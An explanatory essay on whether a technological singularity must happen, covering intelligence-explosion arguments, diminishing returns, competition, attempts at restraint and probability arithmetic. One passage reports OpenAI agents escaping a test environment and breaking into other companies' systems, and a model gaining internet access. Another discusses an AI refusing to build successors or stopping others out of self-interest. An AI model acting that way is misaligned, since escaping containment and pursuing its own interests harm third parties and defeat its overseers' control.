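# Is a technological singularity inevitable? Diminishing returns and hard limits on useful intelligence

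## What a singularity is, and what it would mean for one to be inevitable

A technological singularity is a hypothetical break in human history that would follow the creation of intelligence greater than any human's. In the usual account, machines become better than people at designing machines, and the machines they design are even better designers. Progress speeds up until the past no longer helps people predict what comes next. Mathematicians, philosophers and novelists have discussed the idea since the 1950s. Some think a singularity is inevitable, while others expect the process to slow or stop well before it remakes the world.

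### First statements

In *John von Neumann*, a 1958 memorial essay, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the accelerating progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. The wording is Ulam's, and it refers to technology in general without mentioning thinking machines.

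In 1951, Alan Turing expected that machines, once they could think, would soon outstrip human powers (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, described how this could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could. That machine could design a better one again, and the result would be what Good called an intelligence explosion. People would need to invent only the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

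Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument gives good reason to expect a first step beyond human designs, but it doesn't show how much each machine would improve on the one before or how long each step would take. He had been a little more guarded in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he guessed 1978 as the date and considered whether machine intelligence might have a "ceiling" below the level of gifted people, though he bet against it.

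Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, made the word famous. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first published piece on the subject. He made the case more fully ten years later at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that entities with greater-than-human intelligence would be created, and called the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four routes to it: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He did not count ordinary progress, which he took von Neumann to have meant. Without superhuman minds,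 Vinge thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed.

Vinge also expected the steady improvement of computer hardware to lead to greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is now four years away. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), a November report for the news site Defense One, cites experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

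### What the terms mean

Vinge's word was already a mathematical term for a point at which a quantity in an equation becomes infinite. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) recounts an old calculation in which a technological singularity is also a mathematical one. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are programs running on the newest chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

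Real computers could not do this, since physics limits both speed and energy. Chalmers therefore treats infinity as optional, and uses "singularity" for Good's loop whether or not anything in it becomes infinite. Vinge's definition doesn't require infinity either. Finite growth could still produce a world that nobody alive today would recognise.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, accelerating rise in machine intelligence, driven by machines that design better machines. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a briefing from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes it as years of AI progress in months or less. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only better software from one that also needs better chip designs and one that needs faster chip production as well. In the first type, called a software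 intelligence explosion, the stock of chips could stay fixed.

Recursive self-improvement is the underlying feedback loop, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, with or without human help. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) follows a classification that reserves the strong form of the term for systems that become better at improving, not just better at their tasks. It finds that no system in use has convincingly met that standard. Superintelligence is a level of ability. Chalmers sets the threshold at a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

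Zhang and colleagues arrange these ideas as a causal chain, with self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state. Two of the links are true by definition, since an explosion involves machines improving machines and a technological singularity involves intelligence above the human level. Otherwise the chain can come apart almost anywhere:

- Self-improvement can go on without an explosion, if each round brings a smaller gain than the last or takes longer.
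- Superintelligence can arrive without an explosion, if human engineers simply keep at it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the explosion, now thinks ordinary human-led work might produce very large leaps before self-improvement gets going.
- An explosion can end without superintelligence, if it runs out of room a little above the human level.
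- A singularity in Vinge's sense can happen without an explosion or superintelligence. His biological route involves no machine designers, and a modest lead over human minds might be enough to break with the past.
- An explosion can leave history much as it was, if the ability that explodes turns out to be of little use for anything else.

In an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Yudkowsky complained about this confusion and sorted writers on the singularity into three schools. One holds that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date its milestones. Vinge's school holds that nobody can predict a world run by minds smarter than their own. Good's holds that the feedback loop surges towards physical limits. Mild versions of the three support each other, but strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical growth of computer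 chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting what Vinge's school calls unpredictable and assuming that the new minds would not speed up that growth.

### Four claims in one

Someone who says the singularity is inevitable is making at least four claims: that a singularity is possible, that it will happen if it is possible, that it will be fast, and that it will go very far.

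Possibility is the weakest of these claims. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that engineers should eventually be able to emulate. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do so too. Many warnings are only about possibility. In September 2026, for example, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, together with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that automating AI research *could* trigger an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*).

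The second claim is that if a singularity can happen, it will. Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would push somebody to build it. Chalmers is more careful. His conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Inevitability is a stronger claim than his because it requires that no defeater lasts forever. It is also hard to test because it has no deadline. A fifty-year ban on AI research would have made Vinge's forecast wrong without showing that a singularity is not inevitable. Only something permanent would show that, such as human extinction or a limit set by nature.

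The speed of growth is a separate question. Chalmers allows decades for each stage after human-level AI, and mentions that others expect days. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses arithmetic to show how much the speed depends on the type of growth. A quantity that grows by 2% a year takes almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while one that doubles every two years takes twenty. Both grow without limit, but neither resembles an explosion. Growth does resemble one in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

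The remaining claim is about how far intelligence would rise. Thorstad, who rejects the singularity hypothesis, stresses that the growth has to be *sustained*, because proponents commonly have in mind machines two or three orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A few years of rapid gains do not show that the gains will continue that far. The speed of growth does not determine how far it goes. Progress could be explosive for eighteen months and then stop at the level of a very good research team, or it could continue slowly for a thousand years and end far above anything human.

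The upshot is that someone can doubt inevitability on much thinner grounds than they would need to deny possibility. One weak link is enough.

### Three ways of falling short

Suppose people build machines somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and nobody stops them from continuing. The process could still fall short of a singularity in three ways.

The first is diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort, computing power or intelligence yields less than the one before. Good's argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: a more intelligent designer must be able to produce a correspondingly more intelligent successor. Chalmers considers this the crucial assumption, and diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural threat to it. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over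 infinitely many generations, those gains compound to only about 21% above the starting point.

Diminishing returns do not always stop growth, though. If each generation's gain were 10% divided by the generation number (10%, then 5%, then 3.3%, then 2.5%), intelligence would rise without limit. But it would take more than 600 generations to double and about six billion to increase tenfold, which is too slow to call an explosion.

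A ceiling on intelligence differs from diminishing returns because once it is reached, extra input adds no more intelligence. The laws of physics presumably set a ceiling somewhere, but people disagree about whether it is near the human level or very far above it.

The third possibility is a limit on what intelligence is *useful for*. Machines become far more intelligent, but this matters less than expected. In noughts and crosses, for example, a careful child can always force a draw, so no opponent can beat that child, however intelligent. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay raised a more serious case, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make little progress on them for a very long time. Chalmers has a related worry, which he calls a correlation obstacle. Machines might use an ability such as programming to keep improving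 that same ability, without getting correspondingly better at things people care about, such as curing diseases or making peace.

These shortfalls would look different to an outside observer. Under diminishing returns, laboratories would spend more and more on each improvement. At a ceiling on intelligence, improvements would stop no matter how much anyone spent. At a ceiling on usefulness, the machines' test scores might keep rising while medicine, engineering and politics changed much less.

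### Measuring intelligence

Measuring a 10% gain or a thousandfold increase in intelligence requires a unit, and there is no agreed one. Some psychologists believe a single general factor underlies human mental abilities, while others regard that factor as a statistical artefact. Even if it is real in people, it may not apply to machines whose strengths are distributed quite differently.

The choice of scale can also determine whether progress counts as an explosion. If four successive generations of machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some measure, that looks like runaway growth. The base-2 logarithms of the same scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady growth. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which the argument for an explosion succeeds, there will almost certainly be a rescaled measure on which it fails. He avoids the problem by discussing particular capacities instead of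 intelligence, namely one that amplifies itself and others that rise with it and that people have reason to care about.

Researchers do something similar in practice, with stand-ins that they can count:

- *Game ratings*, such as the Elo system in chess, convert results into points, so that a player with a 400-point lead should score about ten times as much as the opponent.
- *Test scores* give the share of a fixed set of questions that a system answers correctly, and therefore stop at 100% however able the system is.
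- *Computing efficiency* compares how much computing power successive systems need to reach the same level of performance.
- *Time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes with a given success rate, usually 50%.

A doubling on one of these need not be a doubling on any other.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems now do a good part of the work of building AI systems. According to GovAI, Anthropic reported in August that its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, and OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November that a year of gains in Anthropic's benchmark scores would previously have taken two years, and attributed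 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that METR attached substantial uncertainty to the figure and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence for it. Also in November, an Anthropic mathematician working with the company's model Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists the proof among its reasons for that claim. Good's loop is a more demanding standard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey of the research literature, found systems that retain useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones, but none whose self-improvement reliably accelerates.

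## Whether it must happen if it can

A singularity is possible if some series of steps leads from today's machines to minds far beyond human ones and nothing in nature blocks it, but somebody still has to take those steps. Vinge expected rivalry to ensure that somebody would. Bostrom has argued that if researchers keep working long enough, they will discover more or less everything there is to find.

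### The argument from competition

Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or artistic advantage over competitors, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules built into a superhuman machine. He expected any rules strict enough to work to make the machine less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

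The argument for inevitability is that a singularity would result from many advances, each of which benefits whoever makes it. The benefit is large enough that at least one capable developer will always want it, and no authority can stop every such developer. The advances therefore continue until the singularity arrives.

The claim about rewards has held up well. GovAI expects automating AI research to give a company a major competitive edge, and notes that AI companies are already spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. States may see it the same way. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might try to prevent greater-than-human AI, the consensus was that it would not, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first.

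Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. With two companies in such a dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing gives a company the lead if its rival holds back and keeps it from falling behind if its rival races. Both therefore race, although both would have preferred that neither did.

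That result depends on what each side stands to gain or lose, though. If the leaders of two countries were convinced that whoever built a superintelligence would lose control of it and die along with everyone else, even the winner would not benefit from racing. Each leader would want to hold back as long as they trusted the other to do the same. Vinge's best answer is probably that progress comes in gradual steps, each with immediate benefits, and that nobody knows which later step would be fatal. This is plausible, but his argument then depends on people being unsure where the danger begins, so a clear and widely believed warning would weaken it.

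Competition can also make a singularity less likely. The GovAI briefing raises the possibility that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this might take or threaten pre-emptive action. A government that expects to lose the race has a reason to attack the leader's data centres as well as to build its own.

### Technologies that states have held back

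Vinge's remaining premise, that nobody can stop every developer, is partly a historical claim. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas listed many apparent counterexamples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan banned firearms for 250 years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era, and the ten-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller was never built. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and abandoned most of them.

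Maas found that the reasons varied. Sometimes officials thought the technology would not work or would cost too much, and sometimes infighting ended a programme. In a few cases they seem to have held back out of real concern about risks, treaty commitments or public opinion. He suspects that people underestimate how often this happens, because weapons that were never built are much less well known than those that were. People also tend to assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

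Competition does not always lead states to build a technology, but past cases of restraint differ from AI in several ways, some of which Maas points out. States found it easier to hold back alone when development was long and uncertain and produced nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution owned the technology, or when the public disliked it. He judges these conditions weak or missing for AI. An AI company can sell each model while it develops the next, for example, whereas an unfinished ten-gigaton bomb could not be sold. AI also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons workable.

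Arms control can succeed even if some states acquire the weapons, but preventing a singularity would require every capable developer to hold back. Most of the states that considered nuclear weapons gave them up, which is a good result for arms control, yet nine countries have them today. If thirty developers decided independently, and each had a 95% chance of abstaining forever, the chance that all of them would abstain is about 21%. A treaty can raise that chance by making the decisions depend on each other, since each party agrees to hold back on condition that the others do.

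Finally, many of the cases are delays. The Japanese ban ended. Weavers worked for some five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. Neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, may have been delayed for decades because early hardware and funding favoured a different approach. There is good historical evidence that people can put off a tempting technology for a long time, but much weaker evidence that they can do without it for ever.

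### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave an argument that doesn't require rivals. Under his *technological completion conjecture*, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases.

The idea is that choices about research affect when a capability arrives more than whether it does. A government can cut funding for one line of research, but researchers may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make the neglected route easy enough to need very little effort. For example, sequencing the first human genome took an international project thirteen years, and a single laboratory can now sequence one in about a day.

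Bostrom was clear that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with the laws of physics but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research continues in other areas.

Bostrom was sceptical that mere difficulty could block progress for good. If the path is a long series of feasible steps, a longer series only takes more time. Difficulty could block progress permanently only if nobody could break the problem into smaller pieces, as with a very complex system that tolerates no errors and that engineers cannot build by trial and error. It would also have to block every route, including AI and biotechnology. Bostrom suggested that doubters ask whether they think a technology is infeasible or just far away. Someone who does not expect it within 50 years might hesitate to rule it out within 10,000.

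This is a fair challenge, but the conjecture supports less than it seems to. Bostrom noted that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in any particular way, or at all. A civilisation might know how to build a self-improving machine, or Teller's bomb, and not build it. The conjecture also does not specify speed. Bostrom's sketch of a radically changed human condition includes a slow climb as well as a sudden jump, and a climb spread over thousands of years might never produce the break in history that defines a technological singularity. Finally, the conjecture applies only if research does not stop first.

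### What "absent defeaters" leaves open

Chalmers addresses this last gap with his proviso about defeaters. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He assumes that anyone who is able to do something, sufficiently motivated and in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. Bans and loss of interest are *motivational* defeaters, while disasters and energy shortages are *situational* ones.

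Chalmers's definition of a defeater excludes obstacles that would mean the capacity was never there, such as a failure of his proportionality thesis. If it included everything that prevents a singularity, his claim that one will happen unless there are defeaters would be a tautology.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, and he includes the machines among those who might lack the motive. A system somewhat more intelligent than people might decline to build a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it worked out that a successor would not serve its interests. It might also stop others from building one. If it had interests of its own, it could have the same reason to fear a superior system that a government has to fear a rival's superintelligence.

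A believer in the singularity can reply that a single machine that greatly values making better machines would be enough to bring one about. Chalmers accepts this if that machine comes first. If it comes later, the AI systems already in place may be able to control it. On this view a singularity is not inevitable, because it depends on which kind of machine is built first.

His version is the easiest of the three positions to defend, because it commits him to little about the actual future. Someone could accept it and still think a singularity has only a 5% chance of happening, if they thought defeaters were 95% likely.

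### What enough time can do

People who concede that a singularity could be delayed often add that it must happen eventually. This is true in the simple case where the chance of a singularity is 1% in every year in which it has not yet happened. The chance of going 100 years without one is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Over 1,000 years it is about 0.004%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

Now add a 0.25% chance each year of some other event that rules out a singularity for ever. Each year, then, there is a 1.25% chance that the matter gets settled one way or the other, and sooner or later it almost certainly does. When it does, the chance that a singularity settled it is

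1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 80%.

More time doesn't raise the 80% figure. After a thousand years the outcome is practically settled, and in one case out of five no singularity happens. The long-run figure depends only on the ratio of the two risks, so yearly chances of 4% and 1% would also give 80%, but four times sooner.

Time can fall short even with no rival event. Let the chance in year *t* be 1/(*t* + 1)², which is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The chance of getting through year *t* without a singularity is then *t*(*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1)². When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of still having had no singularity after *T* years is

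(*T* + 2) ÷ (2(*T* + 1)).

The probability that no singularity has happened falls from 3/4 after one year to 2/3 after two, then approaches 1/2 without going below it. There is therefore a 1/2 chance that a singularity never happens, even though one remains possible every year.

| Chance that it has happened | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year, nothing else can end the process | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 100% |
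| 1% a year, with a 0.25% yearly chance of something that rules it out | 9.5% | 57% | 80% | 80% |
| 1/(*t* + 1)² in year *t* | 45% | 49.5% | 49.95% | 50% |

Time alone therefore makes a singularity certain only if nothing else can end the process and the yearly chance does not shrink too fast. The yearly chances, added up over all future years, must grow without limit. If the chance in year *t* were 1/(*t* + 1), it would shrink towards zero, but the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … would still grow without limit, and the chance of having had no singularity after *T* years would be 1/(*T* + 1), which approaches zero. If the chance were 1/(*t* + 1)², the sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … would never reach 0.65, and a singularity would not be certain.

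The yearly chance of a singularity could fall quickly because the remaining problems get harder faster than researchers get better. An observer's *estimate* of that chance should also fall if nothing happens. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a singularity is impossible and that it has a 1% chance of happening each year. After 300 years without one, they should put the probability that it is possible at about 5%, because such a long wait is much more likely if a singularity is impossible.

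### What could end the process

None of these percentages is a forecast, but people have published guesses about the chance of human extinction, which would end the process. Bostrom reports that the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30% chance of dying out within five centuries, and that the astronomer Martin Rees rated its chance of surviving the 21st century at no better than 50%. Spread evenly, these come to extinction risks of roughly 0.07% and 0.7% a year. If the yearly chance of a singularity were 1%, the eventual probability of one would be 93% with Leslie's figure and 59% with Rees's.

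Both figures may overstate the obstacle. Bostrom suspects a selection effect, since scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. Some of the danger also comes from superintelligent machines, and if one wiped people out after an intelligence explosion, the explosion would still have happened. The risk might also fall over time, for instance once people live on several planets. If the 0.25% yearly risk in the earlier example lasted for a century and then vanished, the eventual probability of a singularity would rise from 80% to 86%. It wouldn't return to 100%, because a catastrophe could still come first during that century.

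Repeated collapse is a weaker obstacle than extinction. In one of Vinge's 2007 scenarios, civilisation rises and falls repeatedly without ever advancing far enough to build superhuman machines. Bostrom finds it hard to think of a collapse that people would survive but could never rebuild from. For the cycle to continue indefinitely, its cause would have to strike every advanced civilisation and withstand every attempt to deal with it, yet never kill everybody. Each cycle would also be another chance to break out, so the pattern would eventually end unless that chance shrank quickly enough from one cycle to the next. It might do so if each civilisation used up the most accessible fuel and ore, making it harder for the next one to develop.

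AI development could end more peacefully if people lost interest. They might decide that their machines were good enough, or AI might disappoint investors and researchers so much that they moved on. Like an unenforced ban, this loss of interest would have to last, because a single group that regained interest in a later century could resume the work, perhaps with better tools.

Bostrom sets out several obstacles to a lasting prohibition. Enough people would need to turn against a process that currently looks unstoppable. The ban would have to reach every country and underground movement, and last for tens of thousands of years. If the completion conjecture is roughly right, enforcement would also get harder, because progress in other fields would keep making the forbidden step easier. One solution would be a very stable political system with far greater powers of surveillance. Bostrom thinks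 such a system could hold civilisation at a plateau for a long time, but he wonders whether the means of control, such as global surveillance or technology that alters people's motives, would change the human condition as radically as the development they were meant to prevent.

None of this shows that permanent prevention is impossible, but of the four possibilities, only extinction is sure to be permanent without anyone maintaining it.

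### Attempts at restraint in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, this debate was mostly about hypothetical governments. On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported on a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

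Public opinion may be less of an obstacle to a ban than Bostrom supposed. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). But the proposed prohibition is conditional. If the two conditions were met, the signatories' objection would lapse and development could begin. One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

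On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They added that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

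Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that developers who fear where their work is going said they could not stop because of their competitors. Their account strongly supports Vinge's argument that competition would keep development going even if people feared the result. The developers asked for the technical and political tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to stop.

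One company, OpenAI, has briefly stopped on its own. In July, it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a further pause, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. These pauses are evidence against the crudest version of the competition argument, that no company can stop even for a week. They are not much evidence against Vinge, who was talking about whether progress would end, because OpenAI stopped to deal with particular failures and then resumed.

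In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in what AI models can do, while promising that "progress will still seem fast". He gave specific figures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The company is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants the law to impose a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

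In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) called the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, whereas the proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months. Either delay might help people trying to make the systems safe, but neither would stop the process.

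Amodei does not intend to stop it. He considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. But even Lifland, one of the firmer advocates of a pause, would resume development if China were determined to race regardless, which is the case Vinge had in mind. He would then proceed as slowly as the United States could manage without losing.

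Governments have done less than the companies' critics want. In a letter dated 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and urged the companies to work together on it (New York State Assembly, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would each let the federal government block dangerous models, but none is law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). One would require approval before a company *releases* an advanced model, but that alone would not stop the company from using the model internally to build the next one.

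Agreement between the United States and China would matter more for Vinge's argument, since it could remove the rivalry that each side gives as its reason for continuing. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account was that AI should always remain under human control. Neither statement is a commitment to slow down.

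So far, nobody with the power to prohibit superintelligence has tried to, so Vinge's prediction that a prohibition would fail is untested. But his explanation of why governments and companies would hesitate to attempt one looks accurate.

All of these measures are delays, and the earlier arithmetic shows that a delay only slightly lowers the eventual probability of a singularity. With a 1% yearly chance of a singularity and a 0.25% yearly chance of some permanent obstacle, that probability is 80%. A complete ban lasting fifty years would lower it to about 71%, and only because a permanent obstacle would have fifty more years to appear. An 84-day delay would lower it to 79.95%. Permanently halving the yearly chance of a singularity to 0.5% would do more than the fifty-year ban, lowering the eventual probability to 67%. People could also use a delay to build lasting institutions, which could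 then prevent a singularity.

### The silent sky

Human history does not yet show whether a singularity must happen, but other civilisations, if there are any, might already have advanced far enough to provide evidence. The universe is about 13.7 billion years old and the Earth about 4.5 billion, so life on some other planets could have had a head start of billions of years. If a singularity is inevitable once a civilisation becomes advanced enough, older civilisations should have gone through theirs long ago.

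Their successors might also be easy to notice. Machines with no practical limit on their lifespan could spread from star to star, and even at 1% of the speed of light would need only about ten million years to cross the galaxy. They might rebuild planets or capture most of the light from stars for energy. Astronomers have found no sign of anything like this, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

One argument against inevitability is that if many civilisations reached the human level before ours, and each was bound to have a singularity that others could see, the sky should not look empty. It does, so at least one of those assumptions is false. Supposing that intelligence explosions destroy the civilisations that start them doesn't explain the empty sky, because the machines would survive their makers and should still be visible.

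The assumption that there were many earlier civilisations is open to serious doubt. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord examined it in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply several factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins and the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves. People often use a single best guess for each factor, even where the uncertainty spans many powers of ten.

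They used a simple example to show why this misleads. Suppose that nine factors determine whether a star has a civilisation, and that each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the average of 0.1 for each factor gives one chance in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy looks practically impossible. But several of the factors might be low at once, and when the calculation includes the whole range for each factor, the galaxy is empty about one time in five. With ranges based on the scientific literature and current knowledge, they put the probability that humanity is alone in the galaxy at between 53% and 99.6%, and in the observable universe at between 39% and 85%.

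This makes the silence much weaker evidence against inevitability, as another small calculation shows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there were no earlier civilisations within view and that there were ten. They also think it equally likely that a visible singularity is inevitable for each civilisation and that it has a 50% chance, and they treat the two questions as unrelated. If they then find that the sky is silent, their confidence that there were ten earlier civilisations should fall from 50% to about 0.05%, but their confidence that singularities are inevitable should barely move, from 50% to 49.98%. An absence of earlier civilisations would explain the silence by itself, so the silence is only weak evidence about whether singularities are inevitable. It could be a strong argument against inevitability only for someone with independent evidence that other civilisations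 existed.

Defenders of inevitability also reply that the singularities happened but nobody can see them. Very advanced minds might prefer small, efficient computers to vast engineering projects, or might be too strange for people to recognise, an idea that appealed to Vinge. Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett have proposed that civilisations either burn out or deliberately turn away from growth, though in that case many may never have had a singularity.

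One civilisation might plausibly stay invisible, but invisibility can explain why we see none only if every civilisation, and every faction within each, stays quiet for millions of years. A single group that chose to expand would undermine the explanation. Anyone who believes Vinge's argument from competition should find this especially hard to accept. If no prohibition can hold because somebody always breaks it for an advantage, then somebody should also have expanded to other stars.

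## How a feedback loop explodes, settles or fades

Competition and unlimited time can keep people working on better machines, but neither can speed up the work. Good's intelligence explosion also requires each machine to be a better designer than the last, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. Philosophers have debated whether that would happen, and economists and computer scientists have expressed the argument in equations.

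### The disputed step

The disputed step in Good's argument is the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers states as the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, intelligence after 50 generations is 1.1^50, or about 117, times its starting level. If the first gain is also 10% but each later gain is half the previous one, as in Chalmers's example, intelligence reaches 1.20 times its starting level after four generations and never passes about 1.21.

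Chalmers's argument can work even if his thesis doesn't always hold. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. If superintelligence means a hundredfold increase in intelligence, 49 generations of 10% gains are enough, even if the fiftieth brings no gain.

Chalmers's only evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He suggests that the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. A small difference in ability seems to have led to a very large difference in what they designed.

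Thorstad objects that this example comes from a single moment in history, which was favourable because nobody had yet made the easiest discoveries in computing. Sceptics can accept that returns were high in Turing's day and still expect them to fall over a long series of self-improvements. Thorstad also thinks the comparison shifts from intelligence to design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Even if the example is only about design skill, Turing's computers had no obvious ability to design anything, and his own lead in design skill may have been large.

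These are good objections to the example, but they don't show that the thesis is false. Chalmers also answers the second one by arguing that the loop doesn't need general intelligence, only some ability that amplifies itself. Programming would qualify if good programmers can write programs that are even better programmers. This answer keeps the structure of the argument intact, but somebody would still have to show that programming, or any other ability, amplifies itself for long enough.

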